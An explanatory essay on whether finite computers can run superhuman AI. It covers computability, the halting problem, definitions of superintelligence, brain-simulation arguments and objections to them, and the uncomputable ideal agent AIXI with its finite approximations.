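# Is finite computing enough for superhuman AI?

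## What "finite", "infinite" and "superhuman" mean here

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is artificial intelligence that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. Every real computer has limited speed and memory, and people disagree about whether such a computer could ever run a superhuman AI. Logicians have known since the 1930s that there are problems no computer program can solve, and some philosophers and physicists suspect that human thought also depends on something no program can do. Engineers worry about whether there will be enough chips and electricity, and that worry has grown with the industry. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that the computing used for the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade.

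Someone who says that computing is "not enough" for superhuman AI may mean one of three things. The strongest claim is that no finite machine could achieve it in principle, however big or fast. A weaker claim is that a machine could achieve it in principle but never in practice, because the number of steps grows too quickly with the size of the problem. The third is that the number of steps is reasonable, but there is too little energy and hardware to carry them out.

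A method can work in principle but be infeasible in practice. For example, you can check whether a logical formula is always true by testing every combination of true and false for its variables. This always works, but 300 variables have 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when it is computable but the time or memory it needs grows too fast to be feasible. A better method sometimes makes a seemingly intractable problem feasible, and more power stations can relieve a shortage of electricity, but neither can overcome an impossibility in principle.

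### Turing machines and the halting problem

The standard mathematical model of a computer is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a head that sits over one square at a time. It also has a finite number of internal states and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given state and the symbol under the head, which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to switch to. Two rules are enough to print 010101... for ever on a blank tape. In state A the machine writes 0, moves right and switches to state B; in state B it writes 1, moves right and switches back to A.

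The model is simple, but a universal Turing machine can read the rules of any other Turing machine from its tape and carry them out, much as a laptop runs whatever program its owner installs. A problem is computable if some Turing machine can work out the answer in a finite number of steps, however many.

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run for ever. No program can do this correctly in every case. The modern proof is short enough to give in full, and the version below is similar to the one in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024).

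Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. A programmer could then use H to build another program, Q, which takes the text of a program P as input and uses H to find out whether P would stop if it ran on its own text. If H answers yes, Q loops forever, and if H answers no, Q stops. When Q runs on its own text, it therefore loops if H answers that it will stop, and stops if H answers that it will loop. H is wrong about Q in both cases, so no program can always give the right answer.

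Textbooks usually credit this argument to Turing, but Hamkins and Nenu did not find it in his 1936 paper. The paper never uses the word "halt", and Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He did prove that no machine can tell in general whether another machine will ever print a given symbol, which is equivalent to the halting problem. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in a 1952 textbook, and Martin Davis named the halting problem. Hamkins and Nenu still think it fair to give Turing qualified credit, since the framework is his.

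The theorem rules out a single program that gives the right answer in every case, but not programs that settle particular cases. Software tools have proved, for example, that certain Windows device-driver routines always finish. Even for a program that nobody understands, the right answer is either "stops" or "does not stop", so one of two trivial programs prints it.

### Three machines that people confuse

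A laptop has a fixed amount of memory, which makes it weaker than a Turing machine. With n bits of memory, it has at most 2^n possible configurations. A program that runs on it without outside input must therefore either stop within 2^n steps or return to an earlier configuration and repeat itself forever. So the halting problem can be solved in principle for any particular laptop. A somewhat larger computer can run the program and count the steps, and if the count passes 2^n, the program will never stop. But with a million bits, an eighth of a megabyte, 2^n is a number of about 301,000 digits, so no one will ever finish the count in practice.

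A Turing machine, by contrast, never runs out of tape. A computation that stops takes finitely many steps and so uses finitely many squares, which makes the usual textbook description of the tape as infinite misleading. A finite tape would work just as well if more were added whenever the head neared the end. This is unbounded computing, which has no fixed limit on time or memory but uses only a finite amount at any moment. Mathematicians set no limit so that no problem would count as uncomputable merely for lack of memory. As a result, "computable" includes functions that are wildly impractical to compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* mentions some that may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe.

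Infinite computing is another matter again. The usual example is the accelerating Turing machine, an imaginary device that takes one moment over its first step, half a moment over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on. Since

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2,

it gets through infinitely many steps in two moments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) has a recipe by which such a machine solves the halting problem. It writes 0 on a chosen square of its tape, then imitates the program in question step by step. If the program stops, it goes back and changes the 0 to a 1. If the program never stops, the 0 stays where it is. After two moments the answer is on the tape.

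The philosopher Jack Copeland argues in *Accelerating Turing Machines* that a device like this is logically possible. On his account, it could also settle whether the decimal digits of π contain a run of n consecutive 7s, for any n. This does not contradict the proof about H and Q, because that proof concerns what one Turing machine can compute about others, and an accelerating machine is not an ordinary Turing machine. Whether physics allows such machines, called hypercomputers, is a separate question. The physical Church-Turing thesis is the claim that no physical device can compute anything a Turing machine cannot. Since this claim is about the physical world, no theorem about Turing machines can settle it.

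Quantum computers, unlike the accelerating machine, compute exactly the same functions as ordinary computers, though they are faster on certain problems. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a weighted combination of 0 and 1 until someone measures them, and its programs arrange for the weights of wrong answers to cancel out. An ordinary computer with enough time and memory can simulate this whole process.

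### How good is superhuman?

How much computing superhuman AI needs depends on how "superhuman" is defined. Genewein and colleagues use a demanding definition, under which a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, in virtually all areas of human activity. This excludes systems that excel in one domain, such as AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They also distinguish superintelligence from human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks.

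The experts in this imagined contest have only the technology of 2010. Without this limit, a bar defined by human performance would keep rising as better tools made people more capable. In the extreme case, the experts could build a superintelligence of their own and have it do the job.

The bar is still high, since tens of thousands of people working for ten years put in hundreds of thousands of person-years, roughly the effort of a whole research field or a large corporation. Genewein and colleagues add that the AI should do the same work at least ten times faster, which means within a year. They considered a harder test, which a system would pass only if adding a large group of people to it made virtually no difference. They dropped it, partly because it could be much harder to meet, since people with AI help might keep contributing long after AI had surpassed people working without it.

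The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a looser definition. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He doesn't specify how much "greatly" is or which humans he means, though his 1998 definition mentions the best human brains in practically every field. A machine that beat every individual scientist but lost to a well-run institute of 30,000 could pass Bostrom's test but would fail DeepMind's. DeepMind's stricter test is more useful for judging whether finite computing is enough, because a machine that passes it also passes Bostrom's.

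Both are thresholds, so how far past the line a machine could go makes no difference. "The best possible mind" is a different idea, a limit that increasingly capable machines might approach without reaching. Genewein and colleagues identify that limit with AIXI, a mathematically defined ideal agent that no computer can run exactly. Neither they nor Bostrom require a superintelligence to reach it. A machine could outthink every research institute and still fall far short of the limit.

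For the same reason, a superhuman AI would not have to solve the halting problem. Genewein and colleagues list it among the limits on any AI, along with the speed of light and the minimum energy needed for computation. Such a limit would put an AI at a disadvantage to people only if people could get around it.

### Counting operations

For questions of supply, "on Earth or nearby" covers any hardware that runs on energy captured on Earth or elsewhere in the solar system. This includes today's data centres and hardware powered by solar collectors that might one day orbit the Sun. It excludes energy captured around other stars.

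The unit of computing is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP, an amount of work, is easily confused with FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s does nearly 10^20 FLOP in a day. Estimates in this field are often so rough that it is natural to compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10^23 FLOP is three orders of magnitude more than 10^20 FLOP.

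Counting operations is an incomplete measure of computing, because programmers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer of them. The number of FLOP needed to match AlexNet, the program that set the standard for image recognition in 2012, has since fallen about threefold a year. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is hardware computing multiplied by the gains in the efficiency of algorithms. If a new method needs a third of the operations, the same chips provide three times as much effective compute.

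Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three trends. Each year, the computing that chips deliver per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on chips by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion in ten years.

This extrapolation is shaky. A more recent estimate of the algorithmic gains, which they also cite, is 6 times a year rather than 3, and they allow that spending may not keep rising as it has. Before rounding, ten years of these trends would multiply the hardware computing by about 550,000 and the efficiency of algorithms by about 59,000. Energy limits directly affect only the hardware, so a shortage of electricity would cap the number of FLOP but not how much intelligence each FLOP can produce.

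### Who thinks it is enough

Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of copies of a human-level AI, each sped up by orders of magnitude, would amount to a superintelligence. The open question, in their view, is whether growth can last long enough to run them. Bostrom also expects superintelligence to run on digital computers. But in 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that no machine can match a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may depend on undiscovered physics that no Turing machine could simulate.

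## The argument that a finite machine is enough

The usual argument that finite computing is enough starts from the human brain. A brain is an object weighing about 1.5 kg, and it produces ordinary human intelligence. If a computer could do what a brain does, a bigger and faster computer could do more. In steps:

1. A human brain is a finite physical system.
2. A computer program can reproduce its behaviour accurately enough to be just as intelligent.
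3. A computer can run that program faster than a brain works, and can run many copies at once.
4. Enough fast copies, well organised, outperform any group of people.

If all four premises hold, a finite computer can run a superhuman AI. The argument works even if nobody builds AI by simulating a brain. Today's language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text instead. The brain matters to the argument because a single finite route to superhuman AI would show that infinite computing is unnecessary.

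### How much information fits in a brain

In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on the information that any region of finite size and energy can hold. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, writes it as

I ≤ 2πER / (ħc ln 2),

where I is the number of bits, E the energy in the region, R its radius, ħ the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. Mass counts as energy (E = Mc²), so the limit is also a constant times mass times radius. The constant is about 2.577 × 10^43 bits per metre-kilogram. For a brain of 1.5 kg, treated as a sphere with a radius of 6.7 cm, this gives

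2.577 × 10^43 × 1.5 × 0.067 ≈ 2.6 × 10^42 bits.

This upper limit is very high. It covers every state that anything of that mass and size could be in, and hardly any of those states resemble a brain. By the same formula, a single hydrogen atom could hold four million bits. Only a black hole reaches its limit, and a black hole with the radius of a brain would weigh about seven and a half times as much as the Earth.

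Other figures from Sandberg show how loose the ceiling is. If all the brain's mass were converted to light trapped in the same volume, the limit would be about 3 × 10^31 bits. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler proposed a molecular memory that uses about ten atoms per bit, and a brain-sized block of it would hold roughly 6 × 10^24 bits. Even this lower figure is for a solid block of memory, so it isn't an estimate of what a brain stores.

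Premise one requires only that the limit be finite. It still holds if intelligence lies in the whole body and its surroundings, as some philosophers think, because a sphere drawn around the body and the room has a higher but still finite limit. Rejecting premise one therefore means rejecting the physics or placing part of the mind outside the physical world.

### A table of every conversation

The philosopher Ned Block reached a similar result without any physics. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block 1981) discusses the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Block imagined a machine that passes by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every possible hour-long conversation in which the machine's half sounds sensible. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation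 that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line.

Block wanted to show that a machine could pass the test without being intelligent, and he said this one had "the intelligence of a toaster". The computer scientist Drew McDermott disagrees. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), he argues that automatic rewriting could have produced the table as an optimised version of a program that really models a mind. In that case, he thinks, anyone who grants mental states to the original program should grant them to the table too. But the definitions of superhuman AI used here concern performance, and Block's machine performs well.

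In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) uses the table against people who say that no computer could do what a human does. People judge each other to be conscious after a few seconds, but Aaronson allows them 10^20 bits of conversation. A table that lists every possible history up to that length, with the person's next action beside each, is finite. Any function with a finite table is computable, so if something fundamental stops computers from passing the Turing test, it isn't uncomputability. The same argument covers longer conversations, because no observable process can involve more than about 10^122 bits, according to a cosmological estimate that Aaronson cites.

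The same reasoning covers superhuman performance. Suppose an examiner sets questions of limited length and accepts answers of limited length. Each question then has finitely many possible answers, so at least one must be best or tied for best by the examiner's standard. A table of these best answers exists mathematically, though nobody could fill it in. A machine containing the table would match or beat any group of experts on every question.

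The trouble is the size. Take a conversation of only 10,000 bits, which is 1,250 characters at eight bits each, or a minute or two of talk. The number of possible histories is

2^10,000 ≈ 10^3010.

The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store about 10^2930 entries. McDermott describes a way to shrink the table. The machine's replies follow from what the judge has typed, so the table can leave them out of the histories it lists. If the judge types half of the 10,000 bits, the table still needs 2^5000 entries, or about 10^1505, which is still far more than the number of atoms. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how long a test such a machine could pass if it had to obey the laws of physics. He gave the answer in a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015),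 as no more than a few seconds.

It is therefore easy to show that some finite machine would be enough, but this does not establish whether anyone could build one. Aaronson thinks sceptics such as Penrose should have argued that any program able to pass the Turing test needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so that no program could be much more efficient than the giant table. He knows of no compelling evidence for this claim and thinks mathematicians have little hope of proving it with current methods.

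The brain is some evidence against it. The table doubles in size with every extra bit of conversation, whereas a person can talk for decades with the same roughly 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synapses (the connections between neurons). So a compact object can hold conversations, but whether a compact program can do so depends on premise two.

### Can a program do what a brain does?

The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. An ordinary Turing machine cannot do this for quantum systems in the strict sense Deutsch intended, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. If he is right, premise two follows almost immediately, because the brain is a physical system and a computer can therefore simulate how it changes over time to any desired accuracy.

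Deutsch's principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. Lucas and Penrose reject premise two because of Gödel's theorem. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make a different objection. They agree that the mind is entirely physical but hold that no machine will ever match it. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) presents this case, with the same core argument as the 2022 first edition. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) restates it and answers the argument from the brain.

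Landgrebe and Smith divide the world into logic systems, whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations, and complex systems. A complex system evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. Human beings are complex systems in this sense. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, so they conclude that if nobody can adequately model a complex system, no amount of computing will reproduce its behaviour.

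Landgrebe and Smith have applied this argument to conversation for years. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they reasoned that there can be no mathematical model of how people behave in dialogue, so no program can implement one, and AGI is therefore impossible. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they allow that machines can partly succeed, and compare the best a machine can do to a weather forecast, which only partly emulates the weather. Language models are evidence against the 2019 argument, though people dispute how strong that evidence is. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, reports that people disagree about whether these models have passed the Turing test. Those who think they have passed also disagree about whether that makes them intelligent.

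The formal part of the case rests on ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over many players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But almost everyone who keeps playing goes broke, because a single player's wealth shrinks by about 5% a round in the long run (√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949).

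They connect this to machine learning, which fits a program to past examples. Its mathematical guarantees hold only if future examples come from the same distribution as the past ones. They argue that human life is non-ergodic, so the future will always contain situations the training examples did not cover.

This shows that the guarantees can fail, but a program may still work without them. Peters's gamble, for example, is non-ergodic, yet one line of arithmetic describes it exactly. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the example is too simple to generalise to real complex systems. They may be right, but they need to prove that no model of those systems is possible. People also learn from a limited past and then face new situations. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can handle such situations without any preparation, an ability they call intelligence. They also hold that the brain is purely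 physical, so on their view some physical process must have this ability.

In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon makes a related argument. No one has adequate models of the world, so if coping with the world requires them, people don't cope either. If it doesn't require them, a computer can cope without them too. Landgrebe and Smith accept that this defeats the argument Simon describes, but say they never made that argument.

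They have two further replies to the idea of simulating a brain. First, they say a simulation needs the exact equations and starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, along with the surroundings they exchange energy and information with, and nobody can measure all that. Second, they argue that even a perfect simulation would follow only a single path of a single brain and would not predict an open-ended world. The second reply doesn't seem to refute the idea. A human engineer's brain also follows a single path, and she does her job without a predictive model of the world. A perfect simulation of her, connected to a camera and a keyboard, would handle surprises as well as she does.

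The measurement problem matters for copying a particular person atom by atom. Tiny errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially, so no simulation could predict what that person will say next week. But premise two requires a program as intelligent as a person, which is a much looser standard. Two runs of a weather model that start almost identically will soon produce rain in different places, but the weather in both will still be realistic. Similarly, a simulated engineer could come to behave differently from the original and still be a good engineer.

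How much detail the program needs is an open question. Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligence depends on the whole system working properly, citing the effects of drugs and mental illness. But people can still think with a slight fever or after two cups of coffee, so the brain tolerates some disturbance of its chemistry.

### "Cannot" and "do not know how"

The best-developed reply to the book comes from William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) distinguishes the claim that mathematicians currently know no method for fully modelling complex systems from the claim that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith make the second claim and give the halting problem as an example of what they mean by mathematical impossibility. But the halting problem has been proved unsolvable, and Rapaport finds no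 comparable proof in their book. He finds that it instead surveys methods that fall short and cites Feynman and Heisenberg as ruling out the necessary revolution in mathematics. He points out that people before Newton and Leibniz could have said the same about calculus.

Rapaport also doubts that AI needs a faithful model of the brain. People vary widely in ability, and an AI only has to fall within the human range. Every model leaves things out, including people's mental models. A self-driving car needs to have fewer or less serious accidents than human drivers do, but it doesn't need a mathematical proof of safety.

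Landgrebe and Smith answered that they had never asked for perfection. They think mathematics cannot capture even a foraging parrot that solves a new problem without trial and error, and that lowering the standard would not help. This position is bolder than a demand for perfection and easier to test. In the 2026 paper they predict that machines will fail on text sequences that are not in their training material. They discount high benchmark scores partly because test questions often leak into that material.

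Leaked answers cannot explain how a system solved an open problem, because there was no earlier solution to copy. Genewein and colleagues list several mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026, including a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem about the advantage of quantum computers. Explicit rules help a machine most in mathematics, and Landgrebe and Smith would rather test one on looking after small children in a playground. Still, the proof is hard to reconcile with the prediction.

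In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith concede that they do not regard the dynamics of a complex system as uncomputable once known. They claim that nobody can obtain the equations and the measurements. So they allow that a finite computer could run the right program, but deny that anyone will ever have it. Infinite computing would not help, since an accelerating Turing machine also needs a program.

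The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested a similar possibility to Aaronson, that an efficient program that passes the Turing test might exist but take an exponential amount of work to find. That would be a serious obstacle, but evolution produced the brain on one planet in about four billion years without a mathematical model. Landgrebe and Smith would say that an engineer cannot do the same, because a machine always starts from a model. That seems too strong, because the designers of a language model specify how it learns, and training then sets billions of numbers that no one chose individually.

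### Speed and copies

If premise two holds, premise three is the easiest of the four to defend, because the same program runs faster on a faster chip and chips can still get faster. Biology is far below the physical limit on speed. A neuron rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second, while Sandberg cited a transistor in 1999 that switched in 7.8 picoseconds, which is more than 10^11 times a second. He puts the limit for molecular machinery at around 10^15 times a second, beyond which the energy involved breaks chemical bonds. A simulated brain would not speed up by these ratios, because simulating one neuron takes many operations.

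Copying also helps, because each human expert takes decades to train, while a computer can copy a program's memory along with its code. A thousand copies of an expert program would begin with everything the original has learned. Genewein and colleagues add that the operator can pause copies when there is no work and restart them later. Copies can also share what they learn, for example by averaging the adjustments that training makes to each of them. Such sharing has limits, because training a system on recordings of another's decisions does not always teach it to make good decisions itself.

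In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes three forms that a superintelligence could take. Speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. Collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds, organised so that together they far outperform anything that exists today. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly in the way that people are smarter than chimpanzees. Premise four relies only on the first two.

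A human-level mind running at a million times human speed would do a thousand years of thinking in about nine hours. Whether it counts as superhuman depends on the definition and on whose mind it is. A fast copy of an average person would make the same kinds of mistakes as that person, but it would also have much more time to study. No living person could match the breadth of a system that performs at expert level, but no higher, across a broad set of tasks. Genewein and colleagues place such a system somewhere between AGI and superintelligence.

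Their full definition is harder to meet. The 30,000 experts would do 300,000 person-years of work in total. Matching that in the one year allowed would take 3,000 expert-level copies running at 100 times human speed. Outperforming the experts would take more copies, or copies that used their time better than the experts do.

Several things could get in the way:

- **Waiting for the world.** Cell cultures and clinical trials take as long as they take. Thinking faster lets a researcher choose better experiments and waste fewer, but it does not make the cells grow faster.
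- **Shared blind spots.** Thousands of copies of one physicist have the same gaps and favourite ideas, which a real institute avoids by hiring different people.
- **Delay.** As Sandberg notes, the faster a system runs, the longer a signal seems to take. Light needs about 0.067 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth. To minds running a million times faster than ours, that is a wait of about 18 and a half hours for each message.

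These look like engineering problems. Developers can train copies differently, and can put those that need to communicate often in the same building or run them more slowly. The hardest problem to solve is the need to wait for experiments. Even if a system made far better use of each experiment than people do, the wait could keep it from meeting Genewein and colleagues' requirement that it be ten times faster at virtually everything.

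Premise four is a prediction about organisations, so it can't be proved mathematically, but there is good reason to believe it. Human institutions already achieve things that none of their members could achieve alone, even though the members forget, resign and misunderstand each other. A group of copies can avoid many of these problems, and it can keep growing as long as there is hardware to run it.

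### Is there anything beyond speed and memory?

Another of Deutsch's views bears on Bostrom's third form. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone could explain. A person with enough paper and patience can carry out the steps of any program, so he concludes that the minds of universal explainers can differ only in speed and memory, and technology can add both. On this view, a superhuman AI would be something like a very quick person with an excellent memory, and no idea would be beyond human understanding in principle. Deutsch doesn't count chimpanzees as a counterexample, because he thinks they never reached universality.

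But carrying out a program is different from understanding what it does. A clerk who followed a chess program by hand would play strong moves, slowly, and might learn nothing about chess. Differences in speed and memory can also matter as much as differences in kind. If an explanation would take a person a million years to work through, no one will ever understand it, even if they could in principle.

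If Deutsch is right, superhuman AI needs only more speed and memory, which a larger finite machine supplies. If minds can also differ in quality, as Bostrom argues, a better program might reach the same level with less hardware. Bostrom adds that a superintelligence of any of the three kinds could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, so it may not matter much which comes first.

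## Perfect intelligence and perfect prediction

If minds can differ in quality, there may be a best possible one. The leading candidate is AIXI, the ideal agent that no computer can run exactly. Anyone who uses "superintelligence" to mean this ideal is therefore right that no finite machine could be superintelligent. A more popular argument for the same conclusion is that a superintelligence would have to predict the world by simulating it exactly, and that this would take infinite computing.

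### Giving every program a weight

The theory of the ideal mind begins with predicting what comes next. Intelligence tests often ask for the next number in a sequence such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and most people answer 10. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but then gives 58. Both rules fit the first four numbers, and people choose 10 because "add 2" is simpler. Philosophers call this preference for simpler explanations Occam's razor.

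Some preference of this kind is unavoidable. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) considers functions that turn each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. After a learner has seen the outputs for three numbers, 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) still fit. For any other number, exactly one nineteenth of these functions give each possible output. A learner that starts with all functions equally likely therefore learns nothing about new cases.

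In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for simplicity into a formula. Each possible explanation of the data is a computer program that prints it, and every extra bit of length halves the program's weight. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program about a millionth. The total weight behind a string of data x is

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes ξ(x) as the chance that a universal Turing machine prints something beginning with x when coin flips supply its program.

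Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit by comparing the total weight of the programs that print x followed by 0 with the total weight of those that print x followed by 1. Suppose only two programs fit the data so far: a 10-bit program that prints 0 next and a 13-bit program that prints 1. The shorter one has eight times the weight, so the probability of a 0 is 8/9. As more data arrive, programs that predicted a bit wrongly drop out.

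The predictor learns very quickly. Suppose a program of K bits generates the sequence, and the predictor always guesses the bit whose programs have more total weight. The weights of all programs add up to at most 1. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, because that weight belonged to programs that had not printed the right bit. The program that generates the sequence is never eliminated, and its weight is 2^(−K), so the predictor makes at most K wrong guesses. For a 1,000-bit program, that means at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is. Hutter gives a similar bound for sequences that are partly random.

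### From predicting to acting

AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, extends this method to action. On each turn, the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that is higher when things are going better. Legg and Hutter's example is a game in which the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps both coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the player should always guess one head. If two heads keep coming up, the coins are probably biased, and the player should switch to guessing two.

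AIXI assigns a weight to every computable environment, including fair coins and coins with every computable degree of bias. On each turn it takes the action a that gives the highest value of

max over p of Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q).

Here q is a program for an environment that would have produced everything the agent has observed so far, and the sum covers all such programs. A policy p is a plan for what to do after any possible history, and its next action must be a. V(p, q) is the total reward that p would collect in q between now and a chosen final turn. AIXI takes the next step of the plan with the highest average reward across all the worlds it might be in, where simpler worlds count for more. It explores when that raises its expected total reward, since finding out which world it is in can raise later rewards.

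Legg and Hutter used the same weights to measure intelligence, which they define informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version, the Legg-Hutter score, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

In this formula, π is the agent and Υ(π) is its score. The sum covers every computable environment μ in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

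AIXI is perfect only in the sense that it has the best average performance, and other agents do better in particular worlds. Legg and Hutter describe a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and hands one over each time the player says yes. The player does not know that the man will shoot anyone who says yes in the 13th round. Saying yes is therefore the intelligent choice, but a less intelligent player who never noticed that saying yes earns money may survive.

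The average also depends on the programming language that defines "short", so what counts as a perfect mind depends on that choice too. Switching languages changes every program's length by no more than the length of a translator, but a 1,000-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of up to 2^1000. Genewein and colleagues accept that this may matter in practice. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which is about decisions with missing data, rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor.

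AIXI's definition also ignores computing time. Hutter's example is RSA encryption. Anyone who finds the two prime factors of a large public number can break it. A short program can find them by trying every possibility, so AIXI would need very little data to learn to read the messages. In practice, that program would take too long to finish. AIXI is the best at learning from few observations, but its definition assumes unlimited computing for each one.

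### Why no computer can run it

To calculate ξ(x), a computer must add up the weights of all programs whose output begins with x. It can run all the programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and add each program's weight once the program has printed x. The total rises towards ξ(x), but nobody can tell how close it is, because some short program with a large weight may have run for a billion steps without printing anything. That program may print x on the next step or never, and finding out which is a form of the halting problem.

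No computable predictor can match Solomonoff induction on every computable sequence. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows how to build, for any computable predictor, a sequence that it gets wrong every time. Each bit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses from the bits before it. The sequence is still computable, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and flipping each guess. Solomonoff induction makes only finitely many mistakes on any computable sequence, including this one.

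AIXI inherits this problem and adds others. An anytime algorithm for AIXI would approach its choices gradually, giving a provisional answer at any time and eventually settling on the right one. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no such algorithm exists for AIXI as originally defined, with no final turn. One reason is that no program can reliably detect when two actions are exactly equally good, even though either would then do.

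An agent avoids the problem of ties if it accepts an action within some small margin of the best. By also changing how the definition handles the endless future, Leike and Hutter obtain a version that an anytime algorithm can approach. A device that could answer every halting question about ordinary programs, the simplest kind of infinite computing, could run this near-optimal version but not the original AIXI.

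### Finite versions

Hutter's own finite version is AIXItl, where t limits the running time and l the length of the programs it considers. It works as follows:

1. Check every possible mathematical proof up to a chosen length. Keep each program for which some proof shows that it never overestimates its own future reward.
2. Discard any program longer than l bits.
3. On each turn, run every remaining program for at most t steps. Each one outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn.
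4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate.

There are about 2^l programs to run, so each turn costs on the order of t × 2^l steps. For l = 1,000 bits,

2^1000 ≈ 10^301.

Suppose each of the 10^80 atoms in the observable universe could carry out 10^15 steps a second. Even with t = 1, a single turn would take about 10^206 seconds, but the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. A 1,000-bit program is only 125 characters of code. Step 1, which the machine does only once, takes even more computation, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

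Hutter concludes that if any Turing machine outperforms people, AIXItl does too, given large enough limits, though it is slower by an enormous constant factor. The guarantee covers only programs whose reward estimates have a short enough proof, and a good program might not have one. The factor of 2^l arises because AIXItl tries every program without knowing which ones are good. A developer who already had the good program could run it alone, using t steps a turn.

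Later researchers looked for approximations that needed less computation. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller family of models and planned by random sampling. Their agent learned tic-tac-toe and a simplified Pac-Man. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, approximated the Legg-Hutter score so that it could serve as a practical test. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes an efficient form of sequence prediction. The method assumes that a computer can efficiently estimate the length of the shortest program that prints given data within a time limit. If it could, much of modern cryptography would be insecure.

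Genewein and colleagues connect the ideal to language models. Developers train these models to predict the next piece of text, with a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next. If that probability was 1/8, the penalty is 3 bits. The predictor with the lowest average penalty is a weighted mixture of all the processes that generate the training data. If those processes included every computable one, with Solomonoff's weights, the best predictor would be Solomonoff induction. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this by training neural networks on the output of universal Turing machines. Their results suggest that such training can teach networks general prediction strategies.

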